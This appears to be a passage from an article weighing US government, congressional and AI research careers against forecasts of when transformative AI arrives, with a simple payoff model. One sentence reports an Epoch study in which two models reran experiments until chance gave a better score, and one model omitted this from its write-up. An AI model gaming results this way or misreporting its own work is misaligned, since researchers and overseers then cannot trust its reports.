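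To rebuild the agency, its acting director, Nick Andersen, set out a plan earlier in the year to hire about 300 people. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that by September the agency was preparing to bring in roughly 250 of them for its core teams. But those 250 were still waiting for clearance, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*. Five months after Mythos, the agency that defends civilian networks couldn't yet use the candidates it wanted. Clearances can come through in days when a senior official insists, but that hadn't happened for this group.

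Even if all 250 start, they will replace only about a quarter of the people CISA lost. New staff also can't immediately replace experienced ones, who knew which utility to call during an attack and who would answer. Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists similarly called outside help like the reserve a "band aid", according to Dagens. Part-time experts are far more useful to an office that has permanent staff to ask them the right questions.

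The White House's proposed budget for fiscal 2027 would widen the gap by abolishing nearly 900 more posts at CISA and cutting its funding by more than $700 million. The losses so far suggest that the agency once had around 3,300 staff. Subtracting 1,000, adding 250 and subtracting another 900 would leave about 1,650, half the original number, though some of the 900 posts may already be empty. Congress decides the final budget, so a newcomer with an offer from CISA has reason to ask whether the post is funded beyond 11 December, when the current stopgap runs out.

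## Does a government career pay off before transformative AI arrives?

The payoff depends mostly on how many years remain before the most important decisions about AI have been made, and forecasters disagree about that by two decades or more. A graduate who takes an entry-level agency job in 2027 will gain authority too late if the shortest forecasts are right, but with time to spare if the typical expert in a 2026 survey is right. People who can enter government at a higher level have a good case for doing so under most forecasts.

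### How soon forecasters expect it

Most forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the mental work people do, though forecasters define it differently. AGI would probably lead to transformative AI, but the two could arrive years apart.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has some of the shortest timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than replace the AI with a team of the world's best. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

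Their main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

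The estimate is shaky, though. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

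Two founders of Google DeepMind also expect AGI soon. Demis Hassabis, who uses the term to mean human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities, expects it in two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Shane Legg uses a lower bar, "minimal AGI", which means an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. In November 2026 he gave a provisional 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expects full AGI, which could also match exceptional work like devising new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI.

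Experts outside the companies have much longer timelines. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median date among superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, was 2047.

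The survey also covered how much AI will affect society by 2040, which is closer to the question of transformative AI. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that the effect would be at least comparable to that of agriculture, and another 35% chance that it would be comparable to that of electricity.

### Which forecasts deserve more weight

AI can't yet do a whole research project as well as people can, according to *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). For the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither model had seen. After a correction for its slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol got 15% of the paper's improvement, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 got no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced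 a better score, and Sol left this out of its write-up. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still couldn't fully match its result.

This doesn't contradict METR, because a tool can double a team's speed without being able to replace the team. A superhuman AI researcher would have to replace the team, so the Epoch result is a reason to doubt that one will arrive in 2027. It is a fairly weak reason, since the result comes from a single task and Owen and Bye also say that progress has been exceptionally fast.

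Forecasts of long AI timelines have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of over 1,000 expected AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Prize problems in September 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR reported a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

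Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, found that events they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. If Hassabis's forecast is off by the same proportion, what he expects in two to three years could take two to nine.

However, Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Transformative AI is defined by effects of that kind, so experts could be underestimating how soon AI will gain new capabilities and still be roughly right about when it will change the economy. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) also doubts that self-improving AI will lead to a sudden takeoff. Forecasts that transformative AI will arrive in the 2040s or 2050s look too late, but the forecast of 2027 depends heavily on one redacted report.

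Forecasts can also change faster than people can change careers. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had barely changed, but the group's big shift came less than three months later.

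### A simple model of the payoff

Call the years in which people can still change how transformative AI turns out the "decisive period". For each year of a career, multiply the person's influence in that year by the chance that the decisive period isn't over yet. The value of the career is the sum:

value = I₁ × S₁ + I₂ × S₂ + I₃ × S₃ + …

Here I is influence and S is the chance that the period has lasted that long. If the period has the same chance, p, of ending each year, then S in year t is (1 − p)^t. The chance of reaching year ten is therefore about 74% if p is 3%, 35% if p is 10%, and 3% if p is 30%.

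The next table converts the forecasts into yearly chances, assuming the decisive period ends when the event happens. The conversions are rough because none of the forecasters assumed a constant yearly chance.

| Forecast | Yearly chance it implies |
|---|---|
| Surveyed experts: AGI, at 40% by 2050 (80% × 50%) | About 2% |
| Surveyed experts: an effect at least like agriculture's, at 35% by 2040 | About 3% |
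| Legg: full AGI, with even odds between the start of 2031 and the start of 2034 | 9% to 16% |
| Hassabis: AGI, with even odds after two and a half years | About 24% |
| Lifland and colleagues: AI that beats top experts, at 35% to 65% before 2028 | 31% to 60% |

The influence scores below for the three routes are invented, but their timing follows earlier estimates of how long each career takes. The civil servant reaches GS-15 after ten years, the congressional aide covers AI from her second year, and the researcher leads her own projects from her fifth.

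| Year of career | Civil service | Congress | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 to 10 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 11 to 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

For example, the aide's second year at a yearly chance of 30% is worth 3 × 0.49, or about 1.5 points. Adding up all 20 years gives these totals:

| Yearly chance that the period ends | Civil service | Congress | Research |
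|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | **79** | 63 | 61 |
| 10% | 31 | 30 | 28 |
| 30% | 3.6 | **6.4** | 4.9 |

Of the three routes, the civil service ranks first if the decisive period is likely to be long and last if it is likely to be short. At 10%, the three are nearly tied.

The yearly chance of transformative AI arriving also affects which scores matter most. At 3%, the civil servant gets 79% of her total from years 11 to 20, so the result depends mostly on how much a senior official can do. At 30%, she gets only 18% from those years.

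A score of 10 for a senior official may be too low. 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) divides the part of the federal budget that Congress sets each year by the number of people at each level. It gets $4.6 million for each federal employee in Washington and $142 million for each senior executive or political appointee, about 31 times as much. 80,000 Hours calls this a very rough heuristic and thinks it overstates what junior people control. But even with a score of 30 for the civil servant's last ten years, her total at a 30% yearly chance rises only to 4.8, still below the aide's. Someone who believes the shortest forecasts can therefore reject the slow civil service route without deciding how much power a GS-15 has.

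At 10%, the ranking depends too heavily on the invented scores to guide a career choice. If the senior official scores 8 instead of 10, the civil service falls to last place with 27. If the lead researcher scores 6 instead of 5, research moves into first place with 33.

### Where the model goes wrong

**Long timelines may count for too much.** If a student gives each of the three yearly chances a one-in-three probability, the civil service has the highest average, at 38 points against 33 for Congress and 31 for research. About 70% of that 38 comes from the 3% case, simply because that case has more years to add up.

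Adding up a person's influence over a whole government career is reasonable if every extra year brings another chance to improve things. A person with 20 years can fix a bad rule, train successors and try again after losing a vote. But a few choices shortly before transformative AI arrives, such as whether a company may hand its research over to AI, might matter much more than everything before them. In that case, it is more useful to estimate how much influence the person will have in the final year.

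| Expected influence in the final year | Civil service | Congress | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% yearly chance | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Average of the three | 2.5 | **2.7** | 2.4 |

The ranking within each row is unchanged, but Congress now has the best average. So someone unsure about timelines also has to decide whether to weigh the whole period or mainly its end.

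**The decisive period may continue after transformative AI arrives.** On Legg's view, several years would separate minimal and full AGI, and governments might do most of their work on AI then. If the period were certain to last three more years and only then had a 30% chance of ending each year, the totals would be about 16 for Congress, 14 for research and 9 for the civil service. All three more than double, but their order doesn't change. If the period were certain to last six more years, Congress would still be ahead of the civil service, by 30 to 19.

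**Government may matter more once AI is powerful.** The scores don't change as AI becomes more capable, which is unrealistic. A company with a superhuman AI researcher would need far fewer human researchers, but an official would still have the legal power to block a release. 80,000 Hours also expects governments to get more involved in AI as it advances and to create new agencies for it.

This is probably the best argument for joining government even with short timelines. At a 30% yearly chance, doubling the civil servant's influence in every year would raise her total to 7.1 and put her ahead of the aide. However, the extra influence would have to reach junior staff, and in past crises, power has mostly gone to people who were already senior. A bigger role for government could also raise the aide's score, since Congress can act quickly in an emergency. It passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly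 expanded surveillance powers, about six weeks after the September 11 attacks.

The model's total counts all influence as good, but staff can also make policy worse, and they could do more damage the longer they stay in the job.

The value of a government career also includes preventing harm, which is easy to overlook. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees 80,000 Hours spoke to could describe a large good effect they had had, although it couldn't check their stories. Some said they had stopped harmful policies more often than they had made remarkably good things happen. To stop a bad idea, an employee has to be present when it comes up and have colleagues' trust, and new analysts often aren't in those meetings.

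### Dividing people among the routes

Although each person has to pick one job at a time, a group can spread its members across several. 80,000 Hours thinks there is room for hundreds of people to build expertise in US AI policy. If they all chose the highest-scoring route, the last few dozen would add very little, because offices and mentors can take on only a limited number of newcomers.

If sending four times as many people down a route achieves only twice as much, a group does best by dividing its members in proportion to the square of each route's score. Using average influence in the final year as the score, a group of 100 should send about 38 people to Congress, 32 to the civil service and 30 to research. Even a group certain that transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving each year should send about 16 to the civil service, 52 to Congress and 32 to research.

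The "four times for twice" rule is invented too, but the general point doesn't depend on that exact number. When each extra person on a route adds less than the one before, small differences between routes aren't a good reason for everyone to choose the same one.

It also means an individual can ask which route is short of people like her, instead of which is best on average. If most of her classmates who care about AI safety are applying for research fellowships, a job on a committee may be a better use of her time even if research scores slightly higher. Her own abilities probably matter more than these considerations. For example, someone who writes excellent code but hates networking won't match the average aide's score in Congress.

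### The published advice

**Work in government, but avoid the bottom of the civil service.** This is 80,000 Hours' current position, and the slow climb to senior posts is its strongest argument. In its 2019 article, 80,000 Hours used a very simple model to estimate that a federal employee in Washington could expect to spend 6% of her career in the Senior Executive Service. That is about two and a half years out of 40, and they would nearly all come late. (It guessed that its own readers would do better than average.)

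80,000 Hours "generally" doesn't recommend these entry-level jobs. The best objection is that the jobs vary widely, and an analyst in an office with few AI specialists could have more influence than many congressional aides. The word "generally" allows for some of this variation. The advice is a good default for someone who knows nothing about the particular office, but it isn't a reason to turn down an unusually good job.

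**One strategy is to build broad career capital and wait for a policy window.** *The US AI policy landscape*, also from 80,000 Hours, advises people early in their careers to avoid "tunnel vision on AI policy roles". It notes that a congressional intern may spend much of her time answering phones but will make contacts and learn how Congress works. The strongest argument for this advice is that nobody knows when a window will open, and once one does, it's usually too late to start preparing. When Covid arrived, for example, people who had worked on biosecurity for years very quickly became trusted advisers.

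But career capital doesn't help if the decisive period ends before anyone can use it. Suppose a person spends two years on general preparation, with no influence during that time, and then follows the same career path she would have followed without it. If the chance that the period ends in any given year is 3%, the delay reduces her career's expected value by 6%. The loss is 19% if the yearly chance is 10%, and 51% if it is 30%. The guide's advice partly reflects this objection. It recommends that people who expect the most important decisions in the next three to five years focus on AI sooner, and it suggests congressional staff jobs. The two pieces of advice therefore differ less than they seem to, and the choice between them depends mainly on the reader's timelines.

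Lifland and colleagues think that if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, companies won't be able to make it safe in time, and an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement is extremely urgent. They don't give career advice, but their conclusions suggest that someone who agrees has little reason to spend ten years working up to a senior government job. She could instead join an advocacy group next month and help change what members of Congress hear from voters and experts before the most important votes.

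There are two good replies to the argument that short timelines favour campaigning over a government career. First, if the forecast is wrong, a campaigner who said that everything would be decided in 2027 may find it harder to get a hearing in 2030. Second, if the campaign succeeds, governments will need people to write the agreement, inspect data centres and decide what counts as a violation, and some people need to be preparing for that work already. Lifland and colleagues assume no major slowdown in their forecast, so a successful pause would lengthen the decisive period and make government careers more valuable.

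The case for doing research now is that people can use a useful result without anyone's permission. A company can adopt a better safety test within weeks, whether or not Congress passes a law. Short timelines also make research more urgent, because human researchers may have only a few years before AI does most of their work.

That last point also counts against starting from scratch. If the period has a 30% chance of ending each year, a newcomer who needs a year of training and then three years on other people's projects has a 17% chance of leading her own work before it ends. Someone who could publish a good paper in six months should probably write it, but a student who would first need a five-year doctorate has nearly the same problem as the junior civil servant.

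### Three people deciding now

A student should be most careful about delays. If transformative AI has a 3% chance of arriving each year, a two-year master's has to raise her influence by about 6% in every later year to be worth the time, and plenty of degrees could do that. At 10%, the degree has to raise her influence by 23%. At 30%, it has to double her influence, which seems very unlikely for a policy degree. Since she can't know which figure is right, working in Congress or at a think tank while earning a degree in the evenings is usually better than two years of full-time study.

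She can also test her interest before committing. 80,000 Hours recommends BlueDot Impact's course on governing frontier AI, which takes six days full-time and has selective entry. It also suggests writing about AI policy in public, which gives employers something to judge. If she puts the yearly chance of transformative AI arriving well below 10% and would like to run a government programme one day, the ordinary civil service makes sense. Otherwise, an entry-level agency job makes sense mainly if it lets her work on AI from the start.

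80,000 Hours includes mid-career experts among the exceptions to its advice, saying the civil service can be a good path for people who already have a lot of relevant career capital from outside government. Suppose an engineer enters at GS-13 and scores 3 a year for five years, then 10 a year after that. If transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving each year, her total is 9.7, well above the student's 6.4 in Congress. If the yearly chance is 10%, her total is 53.

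It is fairer to compare government with what she would do otherwise. If she already leads a research team and would score 5 every year by staying, research gives her 11.7 when the yearly chance of transformative AI arriving is 30%, and 40 when it is 10%. Government is the better choice if that chance is below about 22%. An engineer who builds products unrelated to safety gives up much less by moving, so government looks better for her even if timelines are short. She should aim for the most senior post she can get. A one-year fellowship would let her find out whether she can stand the work.

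Someone already in government shouldn't judge the career by the years it took to enter, because she has already spent them. A GS-13 with good prospects faces roughly the same future as the engineer, with a total of 9.7 at a 30% yearly chance. She also has contacts, and perhaps a clearance, that a newcomer would need months or years to get. Leaving for a junior research post would usually be a mistake, even if she thinks transformative AI is two years away.

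Her main problem may be that her current work has nothing to do with AI. An official who oversees farm subsidies would score close to zero on this scale, whatever her grade. She could ask for a temporary assignment to an office that tests models or writes AI rules, or join her agency's working group on AI. 80,000 Hours also suggests commenting on draft reports, which she could start this month without changing jobs. If her managers refuse all of these, a sideways move to another agency is probably worth more than the next promotion.
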